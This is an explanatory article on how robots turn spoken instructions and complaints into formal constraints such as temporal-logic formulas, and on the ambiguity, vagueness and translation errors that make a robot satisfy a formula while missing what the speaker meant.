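# How robots misread spoken preferences when turning them into formal constraints, and how they can check with the user first

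## What is a formal robot constraint, and how does language become one?

A formal robot constraint is a condition on a robot's behaviour, written in a notation exact enough for a program to check. For example, "Stay out of the kitchen" becomes a formal constraint once someone defines the kitchen's boundaries and writes the condition in that notation. A robot's specification is the full set of goals and constraints given to its planner, the software that works out how the robot moves. Engineers used to write specifications by hand. Now people without that training can say what they want in ordinary speech, and a translation program, usually a large language model, produces the formal version. The planner uses only the formal version, so if it differs from what the speaker meant, the robot can satisfy its whole specification and still do the wrong thing.

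### From words to movement

Suppose someone tells a robot that fetches things around the house, "slow down when you come near me". *CBF-Based Motion Planning for Socially Responsible Robot Navigation Guaranteeing STL Specification* (Ruo, Sabattini and Villani, 2024) lists speed reduction near people among the crucial safety constraints for robots in social spaces.

Speech recognition first produces a string of words. Software then chooses a reading, which is one possible meaning of the string. Here, the reading is that the speaker wants a standing rule rather than a single slowdown now, and that the rule concerns the robot's speed whenever the robot is close to the speaker. Longer sentences require further choices, for example how much of the sentence a phrase like "while avoiding the rug" applies to. Grounding ties the words to things the robot can sense, so that "me" becomes a particular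 person in the camera image, "near" a distance and "slow" a speed. The result is a formula. The planner searches for a movement that satisfies it, and the motors carry out that movement.

Systems divide this work differently. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates four steps: lifting, which replaces the phrases that name conditions with placeholders; translation, which turns the remaining skeleton ("whenever prop_1, prop_2") into logic; grounding, which replaces each placeholder with a condition in the robot's world; and verification, which checks the finished formula against a run of behaviour. Given sentences with the placeholders already in place, the best translator got every formula right in all three test worlds (a warehouse, a search-and-rescue site and a set of traffic lights). When lifting and grounding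 were also automated, accuracy fell to between 46 and 60 percent. Grounding was the weakest step, since it has to match a phrase such as "the glass for alcoholic beverage" to the robot's entry for a wine glass. The language models tested are now old, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the test still shows that a system can get the logic right and the objects wrong.

### Always, eventually, until

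The usual notations for such constraints are temporal logics, which add operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give a tutorial on the two most relevant here. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". As the robot moves, different statements become true, and a formula sorts the resulting sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its main operators are these:

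- G p, "always": p holds at every moment from now on.
- F p, "eventually": p holds at some moment, now or later.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". In LTL, this is F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Operators can also be nested, as in GF kitchen, which requires the robot to keep returning to the kitchen forever.

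The household sentence is short in LTL: G(near → slow). It is also evasive, because neither word has a value. Whoever programmed the robot decided somewhere else at what distance "near" switches from false to true. Signal temporal logic (STL) brings the numbers into the formula. It applies to measured quantities that vary continuously, and its operators can carry time limits, so that F[0,10] p means that p must hold at some moment within the next ten seconds. Write d for the distance between robot and speaker in metres and v for the robot's speed in metres per second, and one reading of the sentence is

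G( d < 1.5 → v ≤ 0.3 )

A formal constraint might be "at every moment, if the distance is below 1.5 m, the speed is at most 0.3 m/s." The speaker mentioned neither figure, so some person or program chose them. Roboticists write formulas of this form. For example, Tumova and colleagues describe a simulated robot that must keep below a control limit whenever its uncertainty about its position exceeds a threshold.

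### Scoring a movement

An STL formula also yields a score. Robustness is a number that gives the margin by which a movement satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the rules. A simple comparison scores its own margin, so v ≤ 0.3 scores 0.3 − v. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole period, "eventually" the highest. Since "if A then B" amounts to "not A, or B", the example scores, at any one instant,

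max( d − 1.5, 0.3 − v )

Suppose the robot is 1.2 m away and moving at 0.5 m/s. The score is max(1.2 − 1.5, 0.3 − 0.5) = max(−0.3, −0.2) = −0.2, a violation. If "near" had meant 1.0 m, the same instant would score max(0.2, −0.2) = +0.2, and the formula would allow it. Over a whole approach, "always" keeps the worst instant:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score if "near" is 1.5 m | Score if "near" is 1.0 m |
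|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.8 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Whole approach | | −0.2 | +0.1 |

A planner can treat the formula as a hard constraint, which the movement may never break, and perhaps save time or energy within that limit. Or it can treat the formula as a soft constraint, which the movement may break with a penalty, and look for the highest robustness it can get. Tumova and colleagues recommend the soft version when no movement fully satisfies the specification.

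In this example, the robot scores highest on "slow down when you come near me" by keeping away, unless another part of the specification requires it to come close. Creeping along beside the speaker can never score above 0.3, because speed cannot fall below zero, while standing five metres away scores 3.5. The comparison mixes metres with metres per second, so rescaling the two would change these numbers.

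### Rules and costs

Preferences can also be translated into forms other than temporal logic. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, turn comments from people with paralysis into if-then rules for an assistive robot, such as "IF robot approaching user, THEN speed = slow". Each adjustable setting, such as speed or the distance the robot keeps, gets a small tree of yes-or-no questions, and every branch ends in one of a few preset levels. Such a tree is easy to read, and a standard task planner can run it. But most of the vagueness remains, now in the preset levels and the conditions. Whoever configured the robot decided how fast the lowest level is, and "approaching" is a different condition from "within 1.5 m". A robot that backs away from the user at 0.5 m/s, starting a metre away, violates the STL formula but not the rule, because it isn't approaching.

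A numerical cost is a quantity that the planner tries to keep small. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (2022) turns a user's correction into a cost term. The controller adds this term to the cost of the original task and the robot's other costs, then looks for the movement with the lowest total. For the household sentence, the term might grow with every centimetre inside 1.5 m and every bit of speed above 0.3 m/s. The robot could still make a fast pass if arriving sooner reduced the other costs by more than this term added. Some systems learn such costs from examples instead of taking them from a designer.

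A robot can also follow a spoken preference without any of these. *TempoBridge* (2026) builds on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and words directly into arm movements, and makes it respond to "quickly" and "slowly". In tests of three tasks on a real arm, median speed was higher in the parts of the task paired with "quickly", and swapping the two words reversed the order of the speeds. The system follows the adverbs, but it does so by scaling the arm's movements up or down, so neither the user nor a checking program has a stated limit to check the robot against.

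### Before the movement or after it

"Slow down when you come near me" is an instruction, given beforehand to cover future encounters. "That scared me, it's too fast!", an example from Shankar and colleagues, is feedback on a movement the speaker has just watched. Unlike an instruction, feedback comes with evidence. If the robot's log shows 0.5 m/s at 1.2 m, then that speed was probably too high at that distance. But the complaint contains no condition or target speed, and the listener has to work out which moment it refers to. In Shankar and colleagues' study, ten adults with paralysis watched videos of the robot at its default settings and commented freely, in 4 to 226 words. The software then went through the task phase by phase to find where each remark applied.

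People can also give instructions while the robot is moving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system that adjusts a robot arm's motion while it scratches or otherwise touches the user. "Go slower" halves the speed, a factor the designers chose because people could tell the difference. "Go slower near my arm" slows the robot most at points such as the elbow, and the effect fades with distance along a bell curve. Its spread is 7 cm, a value suggested by pilot tests, so only about 14 percent of the change remains at 14 cm. Both defaults differ from the values in the STL formula. Halving 0.8 m/s gives 0.4 m/s, which would break the formula's 0.3 m/s limit, and "near" means a few centimetres instead of 1.5 m. That distance suits a robot scratching an arm but is far too short for one driving across a kitchen.

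### What the guarantee covers

A formula hides many of the choices made in writing it, but it lets a program check a proposed movement before the motors start. The program can also construct a plan or controller directly from the formula, a method called formal synthesis, and prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies it. For some classes of model, it can also prove that no plan will. Lignos, Raman and colleagues point out in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* that engineers who instead hard-code a robot's high-level behaviour often do not know in advance whether the program captures the requirements.

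The proof depends on the model of the world, and Tumova and colleagues stress that assumptions such as a perfect model of the robot and its surroundings do not hold in practice. If the sensor measures the distance to the speaker as 1.6 m when it is actually 1.4 m, the robot can violate the formula even though the controller's data show it is satisfied. Engineers have methods for this well-known problem, such as planning with explicit uncertainty.

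Such improvements don't help when the formula is wrong. Fushimi and colleagues warn that a system that commits too early to a single formula may satisfy that formula without doing what the user intended. The proof covers whether the movement satisfies the formula, but not the step from sentence to formula. A robot that uses the 1.0 m version will pass at 1.2 m and 0.5 m/s, which provably satisfies its formula but startles a speaker who had 1.5 m in mind.

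### From structured English to language models

Early systems kept that step small by restricting what people could say. LTLMoP, a toolkit presented in 2010, accepted structured English, meaning sentences from a fixed grammar with conditionals, goals, safety rules and a few prepositions such as "near". This avoided the ambiguity of ordinary language, but Lignos and colleagues point out that users still had to understand much of the underlying logic. Their own system accepted free wording. A parser found the verb and its arguments, a large verb database matched them to one of the robot's actions, and templates produced the LTL. "Go to the hallway" became a set of formulas that give the robot a lasting memory of having been there and the goal of acquiring that memory. Negating those formulas for "Don't go to the hallway" would only have required the robot to lack the memory, so the system used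 G ¬hallway instead.

Lignos and colleagues tested the system with 14 inexperienced users in a simulated search-and-rescue game. A program labelled each command from the system's own response, counting it as understood if it led to a working controller, whether or not the formula matched what the user wanted. By this measure, the system understood 94.1 percent of 559 usable commands. All 14 users completed the game, which suggests that serious mismatches were rare, at least for commands as plain as "defuse the bomb".

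Neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas came next, and after them large language models, now the most common approach. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula, since a perfectly well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. By that standard the strongest models do well:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
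|---|---|---|
| Robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Sentences with nested temporal operators | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Even the best of these figures means that about one command in 36 gets a wrong formula. The tests are also easier than household use in some respects. Each sentence comes with one reference formula, which stands in for the user's intention, and a language model wrote the rover commands as paraphrases because instructions written by people are scarce. One rover rule, G(person → hold), is much like the household one and makes the rover hold still when a person is nearby. But the translator receives "a person nearby" as a true-or-false sensor reading, so it never has to decide how close counts as nearby.

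## How can one sentence give several different constraints?

When a robot's formula differs from what the speaker meant, the translation program may have made a mistake, or the sentence may have allowed both formulas. In the second case, even a more accurate translator would have had to guess. The two cases look the same to an observer, because in both the robot carries out a formula the speaker did not intend.

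### Ways to misread a request

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vague requests, in which a needed detail is missing or imprecise, from ambiguous ones, which have at least two distinct interpretations. Vagueness can affect a time, a number or a condition, since an STL formula needs all three. The table gives a robot example of each, and of four other ways a constraint can fail to match the request. Times are in seconds and speeds in metres per second.

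| What goes wrong | Request | One constraint | Another constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague time | "Bring my tea soon" | F[0,120] tea_delivered | F[0,900] tea_delivered |
| Vague number | "Keep your speed low" | G(v ≤ 0.3) | G(v ≤ 0.6) |
| Vague condition | "Someone in the doorway, stop" | G(doorway → stopped), a standing rule | stopped, this once |
| Scope | "Reach B or reach C while avoiding A" | Avoid A only when going to C | Avoid A either way |
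| Reference | "Put that one in the sink", said near two cups | F red_cup_in_sink | F blue_cup_in_sink |
| Order | "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" | F(red_room ∧ F green_room) | F red_room ∧ F green_room |
| Condition left unsaid | "Vacuum the living room" | F vacuumed | F vacuumed ∧ G(someone_asleep → ¬vacuuming) |

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses the red-room sentence as a sample translation and gives the first formula, which takes "and" to mean "and then". The second formula lets the robot deal with the box first and visit the red room afterwards. If the box starts in the red room, the robot has to go there first anyway, but the sentence doesn't say where the box starts. Neither formula mentions the box, so unless green_room means that the box is in the green room, a robot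 can satisfy both by going to the red room and then the green room without it.

Words such as "it" and "there" usually refer to something earlier in the text. In another example from English and colleagues, the robot must redirect "the asset near 24th avenue" and follow "if it leaves there", and a translator can resolve both words from the previous sentence. "That one" is harder because the words don't identify the object. The robot has to find it in the room, perhaps by looking where the speaker is pointing.

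Time limits can be ambiguous as well as vague, because a sentence can give an exact duration without making clear when it starts. Fang and colleagues give an example about signals, which for a robot could become "for the next 30 seconds, if someone comes in, go slowly". The 30 seconds might start now or when the person enters. If a visitor arrives at second 29, the robot drives slowly for one more second if the count started with the instruction, or for thirty if it starts with the visitor's arrival.

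An unstated condition is the hardest of these to spot. "Soon" clearly lacks a number, but "Vacuum the living room" looks complete, and F vacuumed is a correct translation of it. The omission becomes visible only when, for example, the robot starts vacuuming next to someone asleep on the sofa.

### Reach B or reach C while avoiding A

Scope deserves a closer look, because here every word can be clear and every number given. The standard example comes from Fushimi and colleagues: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." Let B and C be two charging points and A a patch of wet floor. If "while avoiding A" belongs only to "reach C", the formula is

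F[0,10] B ∨ ( F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A )

where ∨ means "or". This is the narrow reading. On the wide reading the phrase covers both options:

F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

Now take an invented path that gets 0.4 m inside B, never comes closer than 2 m to C, and cuts 0.3 m into A on the way. By the robustness rules given earlier, reaching B scores +0.4, reaching C −2 and avoiding A −0.3, so the two readings come out as follows:

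- Narrow: max( 0.4, min(−2, −0.3) ) = max(0.4, −2) = +0.4
- Wide: min( max(0.4, −2), −0.3 ) = min(0.4, −0.3) = −0.3

A planner given the narrow formula accepts this path, while one given the wide formula must reject it, and both are working correctly. If the speaker wanted the robot kept off the wet floor, the first planner's path will still leave wet wheel tracks, even though it provably satisfies the specification.

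A safe choice in this example is to always avoid A, because any path that satisfies the wide formula also satisfies the narrow one. But the robot may have to take a longer route, and if the wet floor blocks every route that fits within ten seconds, the wide formula has no solution, while the narrow one may still have one. Other sentences have no such safe choice. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) discusses "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same time step, in the next one, or at any later one. A grant in the same step satisfies only the first version.

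### Keeping several readings

Most translation programs return one formula for a sentence, but the method from Fushimi and colleagues returns a list. They want the formulas to differ because the sentence can be read in more than one way, not because of uncertainty in the program, so they use a grammar-based parser instead of a language model. Their method has three steps.

1. **Parsing.** The parser works out how the words group into phrases and keeps up to 40 of the most plausible groupings, called parse trees, each with a score. In one tree "while avoiding A" attaches to "reach C"; in another it attaches to the whole of "reach B or reach C".
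2. **Building a meaning.** Each expression has a fixed template. "Reach X" becomes F X, "avoid X" becomes G ¬X, "or" becomes ∨, "while" becomes ∧, and "within 10 seconds" supplies the interval [0,10]. The program combines these pieces in the order that the tree dictates, so the same pieces can yield different formulas.
3. **Merging.** The program discards results that are not complete STL formulas and rewrites the rest in a standard form. When several trees lead to the same formula, it keeps one copy and adds up their scores. Finally it rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

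A long sentence can have dozens of parse trees that differ only in ways that don't affect the robot. Unless the system merges them, a user would see the same constraint many times.

For the charging-point sentence, the narrow reading scores about 0.68 and the wide one 0.32. These scores measure how well each grouping suits the parser, which has no information about what A is, so they would be the same for a wet floor, a rug or an open stairwell. When the robot must reach B and then C "while avoiding A", the method gives 0.99 to the formula that applies the avoidance only after B. In four of the five ambiguous sentences that Fushimi and colleagues tried, the top-scoring formula applied the avoidance only to the last task. Someone warning a robot about a hazard might well mean the whole trip, so a system that kept only the top-scoring formula would often drop the more cautious interpretation.

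The researchers tested the method on 12 sentences and compared the results with their own hand-made list of readings. Seven sentences had one reading each, and the method returned one formula for each. The other five had two, two, two, three and five readings, and the method found all 14 without adding any. This is good evidence that the three steps work on sentences of this type. The test provides little evidence about ordinary speech, because the researchers composed every sentence from the same few expressions ("reach", "avoid", "and then", "or", "while") and gave every task an explicit time limit. They also didn't have users choose among the formulas or a robot carry them out.

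The method can also miss a reading that lies inside a word instead of in the grouping. Both formulas above forbid A for the full ten seconds. If the robot reaches B after four seconds and rolls into A at second eight, it violates the wide formula, even though the speaker may only have cared about the trip to the charger. That meaning would be

¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C)

or "stay out of A until you reach B or C, within ten seconds". The template for "avoid" always produces "always", so no parse tree can lead to this formula. Adding a second template for "avoid" would fix this particular case, at the price of a longer list.

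### Is it the sentence or the translator?

Fushimi and colleagues also gave the five ambiguous sentences to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from before the current generation, and asked for a list of formulas. It returned 14, of which 11 matched a reading on the researchers' list. It failed completely on the sentence about reaching B and then C while avoiding A. One of its answers was

F[0,10] ( B ∧ F[0,15] ( C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A ) )

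This formula lets the robot drive through A on its way to C, and only requires it to keep out of A for the 15 seconds after it arrives. No way of grouping the words gives that meaning, so the formula is an error, not another possible reading. The researchers say that a different prompt might have done better, and newer models might too. Still, a user who saw this formula in a list of options would have no reason to suspect that it was an error.

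*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a study of datasets in first-order logic (a logic of objects and their properties, without operators for time), treats a sentence as ambiguous when, with the vocabulary held fixed, several non-equivalent formulas are all defensible. This gives a usable test for what counts as a reading, though people can disagree about which formulas are defensible. For example, someone could argue that a careful speaker would never use "while avoiding A" narrowly.

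A more mechanical check is to change only the nouns. Andresel and colleagues gave a small language model six sentences of the form "every request is eventually granted", replacing requests with things like messages, orders and errors. For three of them it produced G(p → F q), meaning that whenever p happens, q follows at some point. For the other three it produced GF q. Applied to messages, the second formula requires deliveries to keep happening forever, whether or not anyone sends anything. Swapping "message" for "request" shouldn't change what "eventually" demands, even if people may disagree about what that is, so the inconsistency comes from the model. A fuller version of the system, which looked up similar solved examples, got all six right but translated "no message is left undelivered" as G delivered, which requires delivery to hold at every moment.

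Some translators cannot express the intended formula. Schön and colleagues built one small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It answers a fixed catalogue of questions, such as whether the robot must visit some place and which one, and assembles the formula from the answers. Their catalogue for an errand robot has no pattern for a choice between tasks, so this version could produce neither the narrow nor the wide formula for the B-or-C sentence. Its output would still be a well-formed formula, because the design guarantees one. Schön and colleagues state that a translator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of intended formulas it can express. Their second, slower version avoids this particular limit by building formulas of any shape up to a fixed depth.

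### How often translators fail on clear sentences

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra get between about 3 and 27 percent of sentences wrong, depending on which of the tests described earlier is used. The mine-rover test, their easiest, comes closest to measuring pure translation error, because its commands use 36 fixed conditions and eleven families of requirement, which leave little to interpret. Even here, some errors may arise because a language model paraphrased the commands and changed their meaning.

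Those two models run in data centres. A robot that has to work without a network needs a smaller model. The best local translators in the same study, which Schön and colleagues trained specially for the task, fail on about 20 percent of errand commands, 34 percent of sentences with nested time operators and 5 percent of rover commands. They also tested 20 small general-purpose models that they only prompted with rules and examples, and all had error rates of at least 42 percent on every test.

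Complexity accounts for much of the difference between tests. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) checked several models on a set of 5,900 sentence–formula pairs, and success without worked examples fell as the formulas got larger, as their time operators nested more deeply and as the sentences got longer. Most household requests are short. But standing rules nest quickly. "Whenever I'm on the phone, stay out of the study until I hang up" is an ordinary thing to say, and it already puts an "until" inside an "always":

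G( on_phone → ( ¬study U hung_up ) )

Familiar wording also helps a good deal. English and colleagues trained a small translation model on examples from three datasets, and it got over 99 percent right on all three. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 63, 41 or 21 percent, depending on the dataset. Current large models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date, but the drop still suggests that part of the original 99 percent came from learning patterns specific to each dataset. One of the three, for example, contains 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas.

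Grammatical mistakes in the formulas are now rare, and other programs catch them. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed output 93.7 percent of the time, but its output was equivalent to the intended formula only 27.8 percent of the time. The older commercial models it was compared with did even worse on the same test. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports the faults in failed translations, some of which had several. Only two faults were bad syntax, while the most common, with 32 instances, was a missing part of the requirement. In 23 instances, the formula could be true even though the behaviour broke the requirement.

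Omissions are dangerous because dropping a condition often makes the formula easier to satisfy. If a translator drops "while avoiding A" from the charging-point sentence, the formula becomes F[0,10] (B ∨ C). The path through the wet floor scores +0.4 on that formula, the same as on the narrow reading. The planner cannot detect the loss, and the robot's behaviour does not show whether the translator omitted the phrase or interpreted it narrowly.

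### Why one correct answer hides ambiguity

All the accuracy figures above depend on which formula somebody chose as correct, and most benchmarks store only one per sentence. If a sentence has two readings, a translator is marked right for picking the stored one and wrong for picking the other, and a correct mark doesn't show that the translator made a choice. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reviews four collections of English sentences paired with LTL formulas and reports both ambiguous sentences and wrong reference formulas. It points out that calling one interpretation "correct" adds information that the sentence does not contain.

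Andresel and colleagues measured the effect in a small test. They ran their system on 36 difficult sentences from the benchmark for nl2spec, an interactive translator, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Under strict scoring, which accepts only the benchmark's formula, 18 were right. When the researchers also accepted other plausible readings, 23 were right. They therefore judged five of the 18 apparent errors to be reasonable interpretations.

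One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." In the benchmark, the condition is ¬(a ∧ b), which is true if at least one of a and b is false. The system used ¬a ∧ ¬b instead, which requires both to be false. For a robot, the sentence might be "when the lights and the heating aren't on, go back to your charger." If the lights are off but the heating is on, only the benchmark's formula requires the robot to go back.

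The researchers then let the system look up solved examples, some of which had the same structure as the test sentences. For this sentence, it found a near copy that used the benchmark's interpretation and switched to it. When they changed the formula stored with the example, the output changed to match. Over all 36 sentences, adding the overlapping examples raised the strict score from 18 to 27. Some of that gain is probably better translation, but some of it, as with the a-and-b sentence, comes from copying the benchmark's convention. That copying helps a household robot only if the people in the house share the convention.

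Vague sentences also distort measures of translation accuracy. Fang and colleagues found 395 instances of vagueness and 483 of ambiguity in test sentences from two standard STL datasets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. Each sentence still has an exact reference formula, so a translator can match it only by guessing a value that the words don't supply. Their main accuracy measure, also used in other work on these datasets, counts how many symbols match position by position. It therefore scores G[0,10] p and F[0,10] p as nearly identical, although the first requires p throughout the interval and the second requires it only once. For this reason, they also checked whether the translation and the reference formula accepted the same sample behaviours.

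The references can also be wrong, because people make mistakes when they write formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found that roughly 32 and 39 percent of the formulas in the two datasets misstated their sentences. Those datasets don't involve time, so the rates may not apply to robot commands, but rates this high make it hard to interpret a difference of a few points between two translators.

A benchmark can store more than one accepted formula for an ambiguous sentence. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, using a logic that also describes which agents can bring something about. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" can mean that each rover can keep itself out whatever the others do, or that the rovers can manage it as a team, so one rover may depend on another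 not to block its way. The researchers prompted the models to give every admissible reading, and a model had to produce both formulas to score. GPT-5.4, the best performer, did so for 68 percent of the 31 sentences with two readings, while the systems compared got 85 to 88 percent of the single-reading sentences right. The 68 percent figure is uncertain by about 17 points either way because the sample is small, and another language model did much of the marking. But every system did clearly worse on the ambiguous sentences, usually because it returned only one reading or combined the two into a single formula.

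A sentence may also have more than two possible formulas. In an appendix, Aruta and colleagues analyse the rover sentence again and get a different pair. In one, each rover can stay out of some hazardous area, which may differ from rover to rover, and in the other, there is one particular area that all of them can stay out of. A mine operator would presumably mean that rovers must stay out of every hazardous area, but neither formula requires this.

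## How does a complaint become a rule, and where does the meaning go wrong?

"That scared me, it's too fast!" differs from the sentences discussed so far because it doesn't ask for anything. The speaker reports a fright and blames the speed, and the software has to come up with the requirement. Suppose the robot's log shows that it drove towards the speaker at 0.5 m/s, gave no warning and came within 1.2 m. With d and v as before, at least four rules would have excluded this movement:

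- Slower always: G(v ≤ 0.3)
- Slower when approaching: G(approaching → v ≤ 0.3)
- More warning: G(d < 3 → announced), where "announced" becomes true once the robot has told the speaker that it is coming
- More distance: G(d ≥ 1.5)

The recorded movement breaks all four, so the log cannot show which one the speaker wants. The rules differ only in later situations:

| Rules compared | Later situation | Which of the two forbids it |
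|---|---|---|
| Slower always, slower when approaching | The robot leaves for the empty kitchen at 0.5 m/s to fetch a cloth | Slower always |
| Slower always, more warning | It comes up silently from behind at 0.2 m/s | More warning |
| Slower always, more distance | It passes along the far wall, 2.5 m away, at 0.6 m/s | Slower always |
| Slower when approaching, more warning | It announces the tea and brings it at 0.5 m/s | Slower when approaching |
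| Slower when approaching, more distance | It stands parked 1 m from the armchair | More distance |
| More warning, more distance | It announces itself and stops 0.8 m away to hand over a cup | More distance |

A wrong interpretation may look right until a situation comes up that exposes the mistake. In an error of cause, the robot blames the wrong feature of its movement, such as the speed when the silence frightened the speaker. In an error of generality, it applies the rule in too many or too few situations, or turns a remark about one occasion into a standing rule. In an error of degree, it gets the amount wrong, for example by setting a limit of 0.3 m/s for someone who would have been happy with 0.4 m/s.

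### Blaming the wrong thing

The speaker named speed, which does matter for comfort. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk down a hallway towards a robot and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.04 for the half who met a robot moving at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 for the half who met one moving at 2.8 m/s. But comfort was linked about as strongly to the smallest distance between robot and person, and more strongly to the shortest projected time to collision. All these links were moderate, and both speeds are well above the 0.5 m/s in the example.

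When a robot comes straight at someone sitting still, the time to collision is distance divided by speed. At 1.2 m and 0.5 m/s, it is 2.4 seconds. Slowing to 0.3 m/s would raise it to 4 seconds, and so would staying 2 m away at the original speed. If the speaker was frightened by having so little time to react, either change would help, and "too fast" would be a natural complaint.

Smoothness may matter too. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports on trials at the same two speeds, in which walkers disliked the faster robot's speed but still rated their overall comfort fairly high. The researchers attributed this to how smoothly the robot moved.

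Other people mainly want to know what the robot will do next. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), a paper on robots in residential buildings, ten people met a robot in a corridor. When it kept to one side at a constant speed, some were anxious because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position, and slowing down would not have made that clear.

Programs that learn from people's choices can also mistake the reason for a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models, which score movements by how well they fit a preference. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The researchers then swapped the colours. A model that used camera images and had learned only from choices scored the right movement higher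 in 16.7 percent of pairs, because it had mostly learned to prefer red. When each choice came with the reason that the cube was larger, and the training method tied the score to that reason, the figure rose to 70.7 percent.

So a complaint that includes a reason is probably worth more than a bare "I didn't like that". But the researchers supplied the reasons in this experiment, and all were correct. A frightened person may name the most obvious feature of the movement instead of the one that mattered. When a user says "This doesn't feel good", the assistive arm from Wang and colleagues asks for more information rather than changing anything. If the user said "It's too fast", the arm would presumably just slow down, because speed is something the system can adjust.

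### This time or always

Wang and colleagues' system can apply a change to the whole movement, around one part of the body, or at particular points along the path, as in "Go faster when you move away from me." It chooses based on the wording. A user who says only "It's too fast" hasn't named a place, so a system of this kind would probably slow the whole movement. If the user only minded the speed over the last two metres, the robot will now take longer to fetch everything, for no benefit.

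The wording also leaves open how long the change should last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that write code. After each correction, the program determines whether the user wants it to persist, and whether it applies everywhere or only within one project. It stores no rule for a one-off request, and it keeps a rule inactive while its meaning or scope is unclear. A household robot built this way might slow down for the moment after "that scared me" and adopt no standing rule until it had more evidence of what the speaker wanted, but it might then frighten the speaker in the same way the next day.

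An agent can remember a correction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested agents based on six models on coding tasks to which users' past corrections applied. Agents with no record of the corrections satisfied 31.6 percent of the preferences. A full list in plain language raised this to 55.0 percent, and a list of only the relevant ones did no better, at 54.0 percent. When the researchers rewrote the relevant preferences as rules with an explicit scope and checked the agents' work against them, compliance reached 70.1 percent. The test doesn't separate the effect of the scope from that of the checking. When a robot has a formal constraint, its planner already does the checking, so a wrong scope is more harmful because the robot will reliably apply the rule in the wrong places.

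Language models can similarly apply feedback to requests where it isn't relevant, which *RLVF* (2024) calls overgeneralization. Its training method reduced this substantially, and the model followed the feedback only slightly less often where it did apply.

A rule can also be too narrow. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) imagine a nurse who tells a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway but follows the steps literally, it still goes to the room and then has to come back. Li and Porfirio's interface removes steps that the robot could work out for itself, and asks users whether they care about a particular action or only about its result. With a complaint, the unwanted details come from the incident. If the robot startled someone while carrying a tray through the kitchen, a rule that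 applied only when it was carrying a tray in the kitchen would not prevent it from startling someone in the hallway.

A robot can carry a correction over to a new scene by storing it as a relation between objects. Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026), in *Pack It My Way*, had a robot arm pack objects while 12 participants corrected where it put them. After an instruction such as "5 cm to the right of Object 2", the robot stored the direction and distance from that object and worked out a new position when the researchers rearranged the scene. For two of the three kinds of preference tested, spoken corrections gave results comparable to those of a human expert steering the arm. But the stored relation is tied to Object 2, so if the participant chose the gap because Object 2 is fragile, the rule does not by itself cover the next fragile object.

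### How much slower?

A complaint with the word "too" indicates which way the robot should change its speed, but not by how much. Wang and colleagues' system halves the speed for a plain "go slower". For "slightly" or "much", a language model picks a different factor, and a single change is capped at a factor of three. Requests accumulate, so saying "go slower" twice cuts the speed to a quarter. In the feeding task, the arm deliberately started slow, and participants raised it to three or four times its initial speed. People can quickly correct a change that is too large or too small when the robot is moving in front of them and responds within two seconds. If the complaint becomes a standing rule, they may not find out until the next visit that the new speed is also wrong.

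A robot can also overdo a behavior that people like. In the *Look Further* pilot, participants liked it when the robot moved from the middle of the corridor to the side. If it waited until it was 6 m away, they felt it was uncomfortably close, but if it moved over at 10 m, some were confused. The researchers settled on 8 m.

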